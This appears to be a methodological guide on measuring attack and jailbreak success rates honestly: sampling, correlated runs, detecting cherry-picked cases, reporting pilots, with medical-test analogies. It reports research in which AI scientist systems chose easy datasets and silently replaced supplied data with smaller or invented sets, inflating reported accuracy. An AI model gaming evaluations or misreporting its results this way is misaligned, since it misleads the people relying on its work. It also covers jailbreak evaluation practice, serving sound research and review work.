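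The approximate 95% interval is 30% ± 1.96 × √(Σ W²p(1 − p)/n), where W is a stratum's share, p its observed rate and n the number of cases tested in it. The sum is 0.00279 and its square root is 0.053, so the interval runs from about 20% to 40%.

This formula uses the normal approximation, so it is only a rough guide with 20 cases per stratum. A Bayesian version in the style of Bowyer and colleagues, which simulates plausible rates for each stratum and combines them with the same weights, gives about 22% to 43%. This range is somewhat higher, mainly because two successes out of 20 in the largest stratum could easily come from a true rate above 10%.

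Testing equal numbers from each stratum doesn't make the overall estimate much more precise than a simple random sample of 60 images, which would give an interval of about 18% to 42%. If the overall rate matters most, the team should sample the strata in proportion to their size, here 6, 18 and 36 images, which narrows the interval to about 21% to 39%. Equal numbers are better for comparing the strata.

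The measure used to form the strata doesn't have to be very accurate. If a team sorts images by the classifier's confidence, its "far" stratum may contain some easy ones, but the weighted rate is still right on average as long as the team knows the size of each stratum and draws at random within it. With a poor measure, the strata differ less, so stratifying improves precision less. The team should define the strata before it sees any attack results, so that it can't move the dividing lines to suit those results.

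Weighting can't make up for a stratum the team didn't test. Suppose it tested only the near and middle strata, which contribute 9 and 15 percentage points to the overall rate, or 24 in total. The far stratum could add between 0 and 60 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 24% to 84%, even before allowing for chance error.

Rescaling the two known shares so that they add up to one gives 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%, twice the true rate. This assumes that the attack does as well on the 600 distant images as on the other 400. The honest options are to test some distant images, report the wide range, or limit the claim to the 400 images the team sampled from.

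A stratum with very few cases isn't much better. Suppose a team hand-picks 20 images from all three strata, but only two are distant. With weighting, each distant image counts for 30 percentage points of the overall rate. If the near and middle strata contribute their expected 24 points, a single lucky success raises the estimate from 24% to 54%. The two images also may not be typical of the distant stratum, because the team picked them by hand.

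### Repeated runs and near-duplicates

A team with ten cases might run the attack ten times on each and describe the result as 100 trials. The repeats help measure how reliably the attack works on those ten cases, but they reveal much less about the population than 100 different cases would.

How much less depends on the correlation ρ between two runs on the same case. With n cases and m runs on each, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision is

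nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten cases, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 / 5.5, or about 18. More runs would barely help, because the number can't exceed n/ρ, which is 20 here, however large m becomes. If every run on a case gives the same outcome, ρ is 1 and the 100 runs are worth only ten trials. A language model at a low temperature can come close to this. In the worked example, the correlation is about 0.34, so ten runs on each of ten random images are worth about 24 trials.

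Ignoring the correlation makes the interval far too narrow. If 90 of the 100 runs succeed, the Wilson interval for 100 independent trials is 83% to 94%. If the correlated runs are equivalent to 18 independent trials, the interval is about 69% to 97%. So if an extra run costs as much as a new case, a team that wants an average rate should spend its budget on new cases.

Cases can also be related without being repeats, as with frames from one video, rewordings of one request, or several wrong classes for one photograph. Xu and colleagues' 72,000 attacks, for example, came from only 1,000 photographs. That is still a large study, but one with 45 image-and-class pairs from five photographs would be much weaker than its size suggests.

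Bowyer and colleagues examined the same problem in reading tests for language models, where several questions refer to one passage. Clustered standard errors, a standard correction, widen the interval according to how similar the results within each group are. In their small simulated tests, the corrected intervals still contained the true rate too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that gave each passage its own difficulty worked at every sample size they tested.

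A simpler approach is to draw the groups at random and test one case from each. If the team wants several cases per group, or several runs per case, it can average the results within each group and treat each average as one observation, so ten photographs give ten observations. It should also keep each group together when it separates development cases from test cases, because a reworded version of a request that the team used to tune its attack is not a fresh case.

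## How a reviewer detects selected cases

A reviewer can look for selected cases by reading the paper, by analysing the data released with it, or by running the attack again. Reading takes an hour or two and new runs can take weeks, so it makes sense to work in that order and stop once the answer is clear.

### Reading the paper

A reviewer can start by tracing the counts from the case population to the reported rate. Suppose a paper reports a 90% success rate against a classifier with 10,000 test images. The classifier labels 9,200 of them correctly, the methods section describes attacks on 25, and the results table covers 20, of which 18 succeeded. If the five missing images were all failures, the success rate is 18 out of 25, or 72%. The paper also has to explain how the team chose 25 images from the 9,200, because most of the selection could have happened at that step.

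A selection rule should be clear enough for someone else to draw cases in the same way. "We drew 25 correctly labelled images at random" is a good start, especially if the code contains the seed. "We show results on representative images" doesn't describe a rule. If a paper says "We use the images from earlier work", the reviewer still needs to check how the earlier paper chose them.

A reviewer can sometimes work out an unstated denominator from a percentage. With 20 cases and one result per case, every rate is a multiple of 5%, so 93.3% is impossible. That figure fits 14 out of 15, which would mean five cases are missing. An average over repeated runs can also produce such a figure, so the reviewer should rule that out first. The reviewer should also check whether denominators change between tables. If a paper has 20 cases for one model and 14 for another, the reviewer should ask what happened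 to the other six.

A reviewer can check whether a team tuned its attack on the test cases by looking for the same images or requests in the tuning experiments and the final results. If a paper describes tuning but mentions no separate set of cases for it, the team probably used the test cases.

Some results are suspicious no matter which cases were tested. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) lists several consistency checks for evasion attacks. For example, the success rate should never fall when the attack is allowed to make larger changes, and an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed eventually. A failed check usually points to a faulty attack, but it can also mean that the rates come from different sets of cases.

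How much can a reviewer find by reading alone? Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this on papers by two "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and write them up without human help. One of the problems they looked for was post-hoc selection, where a system tries several methods on the test data and reports only the best. They gave a language model 200 projects, half of which had this problem, and asked it to pick them out:

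| What the language model could read | Affected projects it flagged | Sound projects it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 32% | 25% |
| Paper, logs and code | 67% | 27% |

If one project in five had the problem, only 24% of the projects the model flagged from the paper alone would really have it, so a flag was almost no evidence. With the logs and code, the figure rose to about 38%, which is still far from proof. The test used a single model from 2025, and human reviewers may do better or worse, but no reader can find a discarded result in a paper that doesn't mention it.

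### Comparing the tested cases with the population

If the team has published its list of test cases, the reviewer can check whether those cases are unusually easy. The reviewer ranks every case in the population by a measure of margin, such as the classifier's confidence, and finds where the tested cases fall.

Suppose 12 of the 20 tested images come from the easiest tenth of a large population. A random draw would contain two such images on average. The probability of exactly k is C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 20. Adding this up from k = 12 to k = 20 gives about 6 in 100 million. Smaller excesses are much less conclusive:

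| Tested images from the easiest tenth | Chance of at least this many in a random 20 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 6 | 1% |
| 8 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 12 | 6 in 100 million |

A reviewer who treats five or more as suspicious will wrongly suspect about 4 of every 100 honest studies. The error rate rises if the reviewer tries the easiest tenth, the easiest fifth, and another measure of margin, then reports whichever looks worst. Because that would also be cherry-picking, the reviewer should choose the measure and the cutoff before looking at the tested cases.

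A reviewer can use the average rank to avoid choosing a cutoff. If each image's rank runs from 0 for the smallest margin to 100 for the largest, 20 random images have an expected average rank of 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. About 5% of draws would have an average below 37 or above 63. The hand-picked set from the worked example, with 12 near-boundary images, 6 from the middle and 2 distant ones, would average about 17.5, which is five standard deviations below 50.

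Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison using 20 test datasets that they built in five tiers of difficulty. They gave the datasets random names to hide the tiers, then had one of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, choose four for its experiments. When the system could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices were from the easiest tier and 9.0% from the second hardest. An even spread would be 20% per tier. A chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the tiers, gave 167.6. If the system had chosen without regard to tier, the statistic would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. Without the previous scores, its choices were close to even, so seeing the scores probably led it to choose easy datasets.

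Released code can also show that the test set isn't the one described in the paper. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems data with 20% or 30% of the labels deliberately wrong, so accuracy on the full test set should not have been much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had often replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented set, and its papers didn't always mention this.

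The reviewer should also ask for two baseline rates on the tested cases, one with no attack and one with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. The noise should be tried as many times as the attack was. Noise alone changed at least one classifier's answer on about half of the photographs in Ozbulak and colleagues' study.

A reviewer can also use noise to measure margin. If noise changes the answer on 12 of the 20 tested images but on only a tenth of the population, the probability that a random sample would include at least 12 such images is the same 6 in 100 million as before. The equivalent test for jailbreaks is to send the tested requests and a random sample of other requests, all unmodified, and compare how often the model complies.

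A sample with ordinary confidence margins can still be unfair, because the team could have chosen the cases by trying the attack on them first.

### Testing fresh cases

Running the attack on fresh random cases is the most direct check, and it doesn't need a measure of margin. Suppose the reported success rate is 90%, and the attack succeeds on 3 of 10 fresh cases. If the true rate were 90%, three or fewer successes would occur in about one of every 110,000 such samples.

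That calculation treats the claimed 90% as exact, but if it comes from 18 successes in 20 cases, it is also subject to chance error. Fisher's exact test accounts for this. If the 21 successes were scattered at random over all 30 cases, three or fewer would fall among the ten fresh ones about once in 600 times. This is still strong evidence that the two sets of cases differ, and it is the fairer figure to report.

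Ten fresh cases are enough to expose a large inflation but not a moderate one. If an attack's true success rate is 90%, it will succeed on six or fewer of the ten only about 1% of the time, so a reviewer who sees that result might doubt a claimed rate of 90%. The same result would occur 99% of the time if the true rate were 30%, but only 35% of the time if it were 70%, so the reviewer would usually miss a 20-point inflation.

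A gap between old and fresh cases has several possible explanations, and re-running the old cases alongside the fresh ones helps to separate them. Both sets need the same model, attempt budget and judge. For a claim of 90%, the results might look like this:

| Old cases, re-run | Fresh cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | The claim holds up |
| 90% | 30% | The old cases are easier, or the team tuned the attack to them |
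| 55% | 30% | The team kept cases that had succeeded, some of them by luck |
| 30% | 30% | The model, the judge or another part of the set-up has changed |

With 10 or 20 cases in each set, real results will rarely match one row clearly. Even a result that matches the second row could mean either that the team chose easy cases or that it tuned the attack on ordinary ones. If the old cases have ordinary margins, tuning is the more likely explanation.

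A reviewer should check early whether the model version has changed, because that can be an innocent explanation for a lower success rate. Companies update their language models, sometimes to block a published attack, and the success rate then falls on both old and fresh cases. If the company blocked the exact requests in the paper, the attack may even succeed less often on the old cases than on the fresh ones. The reviewer should therefore use the original version if it is still available.

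A different judge can produce the same pattern. If the team kept the model's responses, the reviewer can score them with the new judge without rerunning the attack. If the original judge counted 18 successes in 20 responses and the new one counts 7 in the same 20, most of the drop from 90% comes from the change of judge, and the cases may be typical.

The fresh cases may also come from the wrong population. If the paper limits its claim to photographs of cats, a low success rate on aeroplanes doesn't contradict it. The reviewer should draw cases from the population the paper states, even if it is narrow. If the methods section states a narrow population but the abstract claims a general result, that is a separate problem, which the reviewer can point out without running any tests.

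### The DEEPSEC critique

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) shows how several of these checks work in practice. Ling and colleagues had re-implemented many attacks on image classifiers, along with defences, on the DEEPSEC platform to compare them. Carlini objected to both the experiments and the analysis.

One objection was that the results had no error bars. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of a simple attack called FGSM 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. DEEPSEC had reported 30.4%, well within one standard deviation of that average. But if two attacks vary this much and each runs once, the difference between their rates has a standard deviation of 6.8 × √2, or 9.6 points. The rates would have to differ by about 19 points before a reader could be fairly confident that one attack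 was better. Many of the differences in DEEPSEC's table were smaller than that.

The variation probably didn't come from the choice of images alone. If each run used 1,000 images, random sampling would give a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. An interval calculated from the number of images would therefore have been far too narrow, and only repeated runs could show this.

Carlini exposed the more serious problem with DEEPSEC's FGSM by writing a separate version of the attack. On the same model, his version succeeded 66% of the time, nearly five standard deviations above the average for DEEPSEC's version. Repeated runs had not revealed the problem because they show how much a team's results vary, but any mistake in the code affects every run.

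The critique also found that the success rates in DEEPSEC were calculated over different numbers of images. DEEPSEC made altered images using an undefended model and tested the defended models only on those that fooled it. Against one defence, an attack called LLC had a success rate of 39% on 134 of its 1,000 images, while ILLC, a stronger, repeated version, had a rate of 16.3% on all 1,000. From these counts, a reviewer could work out that LLC fooled the defended model about 52 times and ILLC 163 times. If the 866 untested LLC images would all have failed, LLC's rate over the full set is about 5%, below ILLC's. That 5% is a minimum, because some of the 866 might have succeeded.

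DEEPSEC's results also failed a consistency check. One attack succeeded less often when it could change each pixel by up to 0.6 (on a scale from 0 to 1) than when the limit was 0.2. An attacker with the larger limit can always make the smaller change, so the success rate should not have fallen.

Most of the errors that Carlini identified made attacks look weaker than they were, so DEEPSEC is not an example of a team inflating its attack's success rate. The exception is the filter on LLC, which probably removed many of the harder images. The same checks can find errors in either direction, but a reviewer who looks only for inflated rates may miss errors that understate an attack's strength.

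### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called spectrum bias, for decades. A test for a disease usually detects severe cases more easily than mild ones, so a study of severely ill patients makes the test look more accurate than it will be in an ordinary clinic. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) defines the bias as a difference in a test's accuracy between patients in whom the same disease presents differently. Selecting doubtful images favors an attack in the same way that selecting clear-cut patients favors a medical test.

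Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, tried to measure the effect of such flaws. They collected 184 studies of 218 tests and compared studies with a particular flaw to studies of the same test without it. Studies with unrepresentative patients tended to overestimate accuracy.

A later comparison of 487 other studies used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A test that is right for 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people has a ratio of 4 / 0.25 = 16. The table shows how each way of choosing patients changed the ratio on average, and what that would do to the apparent accuracy of this test:

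| How the study chose its patients | Effect on the odds ratio (95% interval) | Apparent accuracy of an 80% test |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy volunteers | × 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 90% |
| Not every eligible patient in turn | × 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 83% |
| By referral for the test, not by symptoms | × 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 74% |

The largest effect is the least certain, because only five studies used that design. Selection can also lower a result, as in the last row.

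The size of the effect differs greatly between tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in the comparison studies. (This is presumably an odds ratio too, since a percentage could hardly rise that much.) *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change after removing four studies that had recruited people not suspected of having the disease. However, only five studies were left, and the interval for the share of infections detected ran from 59% to 92%, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

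Some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect", because the result is valid for the kind of patient in the study. Similarly, a 90% success rate on near-boundary images is valid for that kind of image.

### QUADAS-2

Reviewers of medical test studies often use a standard form called *QUADAS-2*. It has them draw a flow diagram of the study's patients, much like following the counts in an attack study, and then answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" to a series of questions. The three on patient selection carry over easily:

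| Question about patients | Equivalent for an attack study |
|---|---|
| Did the study enrol a random sample, or every eligible patient in turn? | Did the team draw cases at random, or take every eligible case in a fixed order? |
| Did it avoid a case-control design, which recruits known patients and healthy people separately? | Did it avoid building the test set from cases whose outcome it already knew or could guess? |
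| Did it avoid inappropriate exclusions? | Does a rule written before the results explain every excluded case? |

In the version of the form on the University of Bristol's website, reviewers also describe any patients the study left out of its results table. In an attack study, the equivalents would be the crashed runs and "invalid" cases.

*QUADAS-2* separates the risk of bias from applicability, which is whether the study's patients match the reviewer's question. An attack study can use a random sample of cat photographs and still be a poor guide to photographs in general. A reviewer who separates the two can point out this limit without suggesting that the team selected its photographs unfairly.

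Reviewers regularly find these problems. *Kidney injury molecule 1 in the early detection of acute kidney injury*, a review of 41 studies of a kidney test, rated 14 studies at high risk of bias in patient selection and two as unclear. However, two reviewers can easily disagree. When two people independently applied the form to the same studies, they reached at least moderate agreement on only 14% of its items. A reviewer should therefore record the evidence for each answer, such as the sentence that describes the selection rule, so that others can check it.

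*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* applied an earlier version of the form outside medicine, to research on police officers who assess whether someone has taken drugs. One study included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired and who looked impaired on a brief examination. In a laboratory study, the officers were less accurate when people had taken a lower dose. The dose determines how easy each case is, much as the margin does for images.

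Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) note in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that case-control designs are not recommended as the main way to evaluate a medical test, except at the very beginning. A reviewer can be similarly lenient with a pilot study of an attack, as long as the team doesn't present its success rate as a general one.

### What conference checklists ask

Machine learning conferences have checklists too, but they cover case selection only indirectly. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest of these conferences, requires authors to answer 16 questions and rejects papers that leave the checklist out. None of the questions asks how the authors picked their test cases. Several come close:

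- whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's scope;
- whether the paper gives the experimental details, including how the data was split and how the authors chose their settings;
- whether it reports error bars or other information about statistical significance;
- how much computing the experiments took, and whether the whole project took more than the paper reports.

A team that hand-picked 20 easy images could answer the first three questions favourably without saying how it chose the images. It could even supply a correctly calculated interval.

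The question about computing is useful because its guidelines mention preliminary and failed experiments left out of the paper. Suppose a paper reports 20 attacks that took three hours each, or 60 hours in all, while the whole project took 600. The remaining 540 hours would have been enough for another 180 attacks. Most of that time may have gone on debugging, but the reviewer has good reason to ask whether the team ran the final version on any other cases.

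NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers to assess the rigour of "task design, item selection, and evaluation setup" in papers that introduce or analyse a benchmark. The guidelines apply only to the Evaluations & Datasets track, so they would not cover a main-track paper that tests a new attack on 20 images. The track also forbids reviewers from using language models, which rules out automated audits like the one Luo and colleagues tested, at least during review.

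Conferences also differ in when they require a reproducibility checklist. AISTATS, a smaller conference, encourages authors to include one when they submit but requires it only later, so reviewers may have to write their first assessment without it.

Adding a question on case selection would take little space. It could ask authors to state the case population, the selection rule, how many cases they tried and how many they counted. Dishonest authors could still lie, but a team that had never thought about its selection rule would have to work out what it was.

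### What the checks cannot establish

A reviewer can't detect undisclosed runs from the paper alone. If a team drew ten random sets of images and reported only the best, the reviewer may find the other nine in the logs, but only if the team kept and released the logs for every run. The reviewer can still test the attack on fresh cases, which would show that the reported rate was too high but not why.

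An odd sample doesn't show intent either. Besides The AI Scientist v2, Luo and colleagues tested a system called Agent Laboratory. In 82.4% of the runs where it chose any of the datasets, it took the first four on the list. The order was random, so this did no harm, but if the list had started with the easiest datasets, taking the first four would have produced a very favourable selection. People can make this mistake too, for example by taking the first 20 images from a file without realising that an earlier program had sorted it by confidence. They may also have reused cases from an older study.

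The reviewer should therefore describe what the check found and ask the team to explain it. Anyone with the data can verify a statement such as "Twelve of the 20 images come from the easiest tenth of the test set, and the paper does not explain how the authors chose them."

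## How to report a pilot result

A team that runs a pilot study can answer most of a reviewer's questions in advance with about a page of reporting.

### What a reader needs to know

To judge how far a pilot's result reaches, a reader needs:

- the case population, because the success rate applies only to the cases in it;
- the selection rule and the date on which the team fixed it, because a team that writes its rule after seeing results can choose one that suits them;
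- the numbers of eligible, drawn, attempted, excluded and successful cases, with a reason for every exclusion, so that readers can see where cases dropped out and recalculate the rate with another denominator;
- the attempt budget, including how many versions of the attack the team tried, because more tries produce more successes;
- the judge and its error rate on responses from this study, because a judge that did well elsewhere may make more mistakes here;
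- the baseline rate with the same number of attempts, which shows how many of the successes the attack added;
- the results for each stratum, with intervals, because someone whose own cases are mostly hard needs the rate for hard cases.

The counts also have to use the same unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on the language model Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of them, or 1.2% (exact 95% interval 0.3% to 3.1%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. The rate per response matters more to users, because they receive responses, but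 readers can't calculate it from the report.

In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### A filled-in report

Suppose a team runs a pilot of a jailbreak on one language model. Its report, with invented numbers, could look like this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Case population | 400 requests from a public collection. The team checked that a helpful answer to each would break the model's usage policy, and had already removed 25 development cases. |
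| Selection rule | 40 requests drawn at random. The team fixed the rule and the seed on 1 September, before attacking any of the 400. |
| Counts | 400 eligible, 40 drawn, 3 excluded, 37 attempted, 14 successes |
| Reasons for exclusion | Two requests were too long for the attack's template, and one was in a language that the attack doesn't support. |
| Attempt budget | Five responses per request, using one fixed version of the attack |
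| Judge | A language model, which counts a request as a success if any of the five responses gives real help. People read all 185 responses without seeing its verdicts. It wrongly counted 1 of 23 failures as a success and missed 1 of 14 real successes. |
| Baseline rate | With five responses to each unmodified request, the model gave real help at least once for 60 of the 400 requests (15%), including 6 of the 40 drawn. |
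| Success rate | 14/40 = 35% (exact 95% interval 21% to 52%), or 14/37 = 38% (22% to 55%) |

The judge and the human readers both counted 14 successes, but they disagreed about two requests. The errors cancelled out here but might not in another sample. Nguyen and colleagues warn that matching totals don't show a judge is correct, because it may still be wrong about individual responses. In a pilot this small, people can check every verdict.

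The team used the baseline test to form two strata, so it knows how many of the 400 requests belong to each:

| Stratum | Eligible | Drawn | Excluded | Successes | Rate among drawn (exact 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at least once without the attack | 60 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 83% (36% to 99.6%) |
| Never answered without the attack | 340 | 34 | 3 | 9 | 26% (13% to 44%) |

Five of the 14 successes came from requests that the model would also answer without the attack, so the second stratum better shows what the attack adds. Its success rate is 26%, compared with 35% overall, a difference that readers couldn't see from the total alone.

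Both overall rates are correct, but they support different claims. The 35% estimates how often the attack works on a request from the population of 400. The three drawn requests that the attack can't handle count as failures here, because an attacker who wanted an answer to one of them would have failed. The 38% estimates how often the attack works on requests it can handle. To use this figure, the team has to narrow its claim to those requests and report how many of the 400 there are. It can count them by checking their length and language, without running the attack.

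The right denominator depends on why a case dropped out. If the three requests had been harmless questions, they would not have belonged in the population, and the rate to report would be 14/37. If a server failure had destroyed their results, the rate in the sample would be between 14/40 and 17/40, or 35% and 42.5%.

With three exclusions, the choice of denominator changes the result by only 3 percentage points, much less than the width of either interval. If the attack had been unable to handle 20 of the 40 requests, the same 14 successes would have given 35% of all requests or 70% of those it could handle.

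A pilot with no successes needs the same report. If the attack had failed on all 40 requests, the exact interval would run from 0% to 9%, so the attack could still work on about one request in eleven. Kaur also recommends testing the procedure on a positive control, a model already known to produce the harmful behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell whether the model resisted the attack or the attack's code had a bug.

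### Rewriting a misleading claim

Suppose a team tests an attack on 20 photographs near an image classifier's decision boundary, succeeds on 18, and writes in its abstract, "Our attack succeeds 90% of the time." The percentage is right, but the sentence omits that the photographs were near the decision boundary. An accurate version depends on what the team wants to claim.

To claim only that the attack is possible, it could write:

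> "Our attack can make this classifier mislabel photographs that it originally labelled correctly. We chose photographs close to the decision boundary, so our results do not show how often the attack works in general."

This version has no percentage, because one success would support it as well as 18 would. Saying how easy the displayed examples were would also help. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), recommends something similar for test questions. Its sample wording places an example question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. An attack paper could give the margin rank of each photograph it shows, so that readers don't mistake an unusually easy one for a typical one.

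To give a rate for near-boundary cases, the team could write:

> "The attack succeeded on 18 of 20 photographs drawn at random from the 100 closest to the decision boundary (90%, exact 95% interval 68% to 99%)."

This is accurate only if the team drew the 20 at random from those 100. If it picked them by hand, it should write "on 18 of the 20 near-boundary photographs that we picked" and leave out the interval, because an interval would suggest that the result applies to the other 80.

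If readers are likely to want a general rate, the team can explain what it would take to get one:

> "We have not measured the attack's success rate across all the photographs that this classifier labels correctly. A test on about 100 of them, drawn at random, would estimate that rate to within roughly 10 percentage points."

The important condition has to appear in the same sentence as the number or right next to it. A limitation stated on page nine doesn't help someone who reads only the abstract or who copies the 90% into a table comparing several attacks.

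### Rescuing a hand-picked pilot

A team that has already hand-picked its cases can still describe how it chose them, report the result as a demonstration, and run a small confirmatory test on fresh cases.

The description should include cases that the team tried and dropped. "We tried the attack on 31 photographs with low classifier confidence and kept the 20 on which an early version looked promising" is much more informative than "we selected 20 photographs". If the team no longer remembers how many it tried, it should say so.

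Before the confirmatory test, the team writes a plan for the draw, the settings and the exclusions. Kaur recommends registering the sampling strategy and the decision criteria in advance to stop evaluators from reframing the result afterwards. The team can put a dated copy of the plan in a public registry or send one to someone outside the project.

The plan should also state which results would support which claims. Suppose the team wants to show that the attack works on more than half of the population, and it can test only 20 fresh cases. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is above 50% only if at least 15 of them succeed. If the true rate is 90%, the attack has a 99% chance of reaching 15. If the true rate is 70%, the chance is only about 42%, so the test would probably fail to support a true claim. With 40 cases, the attack would need 27 successes, and at the same true rate of 70%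 it would have about a 70% chance of reaching them. A team that does this calculation before testing may decide to test more cases or make a more modest claim.

Suppose the attack succeeds on 6 of the 20 fresh photographs. The team should report both results, for example as "18 of 20 hand-picked near-boundary photographs and 6 of 20 drawn at random from the full population". It shouldn't combine them into 24 of 40, or 60%, because half of those photographs were hand-picked. The estimated success rate for the full population is 30%, with an exact interval of 12% to 54%.

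After a disappointing result, the team can improve the attack and try the same 20 photographs again. But those photographs are now development cases, so the improved attack needs testing on a fresh draw. The paper should also report the first confirmatory result. If the team can't run a confirmatory test, it can still publish the demonstration, preferably without a percentage in the abstract.

### Releasing logs without the attack

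A one-page report can't anticipate every comparison that readers will want to make. The jailbreak pilot shows why Chouldechova and colleagues consider detailed logs so important for later corrections. It allowed five attempts per request, and a reader might want to compare it with an attack that had only one. The 14 successful requests could have produced anywhere from 14 to 70 successful responses. If the excluded requests count as failures, the success rate with one attempt could therefore be anything from 7% to 35%. A log with one row per request settles the question:

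| Case | Successes without the attack | Status | Successes with the attack | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A07 | 0 of 5 | Attempted | 2 of 5 | Agrees with the judge |
| A12 | 0 of 5 | Excluded, too long | – | – |
| A23 | 3 of 5 | Attempted | 5 of 5 | Agrees with the judge |
| A31 | 0 of 5 | Attempted | 1 of 5 | Judge's false alarm |

With all 40 rows, readers could calculate the success rate for one attempt, remove the judge's mistakes, count the exclusions differently, or compare the attack with the baseline on each request. For an image study, the log would also include each photograph's margin, so reviewers could check whether the tested cases were unusually easy.

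The team needs to keep more detailed records than this for itself. Nguyen and colleagues recommend storing every prompt and response in order, along with failed calls, retries, and the scores used to decide when to stop an attack or which response to keep. They acknowledge that their own experiments don't document a saved history of attempts for each request. The team should set up logging before running the attack.

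Publishing logs can cause harm if the attacks still work. Anyone can copy the prompts, and the responses may contain dangerous instructions. The developer of a hosted model can try to block a published attack, but nobody can update every copy of a model whose weights are public. These are good reasons to withhold some prompts and responses, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of excluded cases or a table like the one above, which contains no attack content.

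If the requests come from a public collection, publishing their original identifiers lets other people check the team's selection. It also shows which harmful requests the model sometimes answers, and an attacker could start with those. When that is a serious concern, the team can replace the identifiers with random codes and give the key to someone it trusts. Hashing each request with a standard function isn't enough, because anyone with the collection can hash every request in it and look for matches. There is usually little reason to hide the identifiers of harmless cases, such as photographs of dogs and aeroplanes.

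If a log omits the responses, readers can't score them with a different judge and have to trust the recorded verdicts. For sensitive tests, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from it. In an attack study, that body could score a random sample of the responses and check that the public log matches the private one.

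### What reporting standards already require

Standards for AI evaluations have begun to appear, but most are for ordinary benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. It invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft set of practices for testing language models. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document for automated evaluations. The document doesn't cover "red-team testing", which includes jailbreak studies, or how evaluators should build their own tests.

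Three more detailed proposals cover many of the items a pilot should report. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Kaur's template has 22 fields for tests in which a model produced no harmful output. Nguyen and colleagues propose a record specifically for jailbreak comparisons.

| Item | McCaslin and colleagues | Kaur | Nguyen and colleagues |
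|---|---|---|---|
| Case population | Size of the full test | Harm category and threat model | Sources, categories and inclusion rules |
| Selection rule | If the team used only part of a test | Not in the template | Yes |
| Date of the rule | No | Not in the template | No |
| Excluded cases | Ambiguous questions | No | Failed calls and unreadable outputs |
| Attempt budget | Yes | Responses per prompt | Yes |
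| Judge's error rate | Agreement with people or another judge | No | Yes, by attack or type of harm where possible |
| Baseline rate | Human performance or another comparison | Rate on a model with acceptable risk | Unmodified requests with the same budget |
| Intervals | Yes | Yes, exact | Variation between complete runs |

Some of these requirements are weaker than they look. Under STREAM, a report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. A team that tested 20 questions from a longer test gets half a point for stating the number, even if it doesn't explain how it chose them. If it instead wrote a test of 20 hand-picked questions and used them all, it gets the full point without any explanation, because it left no questions out. A team can also get full credit for the criterion on validating an automated judge without checking the judge,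 if it explains why it didn't.

McCaslin and colleagues note that STREAM covers only the quality of reporting and isn't sufficient for red-teaming. Its criterion on results under different test conditions is meant partly to discourage cherry-picking, but it concerns the conditions a team reports, not the cases it tests.

None of the three has a field for the date the team fixed its selection rule, although Kaur separately recommends registering the sampling strategy in advance. None requires a full count of eligible, drawn, attempted, excluded and successful cases either. For a small jailbreak study, the record by Nguyen and colleagues is the best starting point, and the team can add the date and the counts in two lines.

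Readers also need a convention for interpreting what a paper leaves out. *Evaluation Cards*, a project by the EvalEval Coalition of AI evaluation researchers, treats every absent field as "a claim not made". By that convention, a paper that gives a 90% success rate but no selection rule has made no claim about cases it didn't test.
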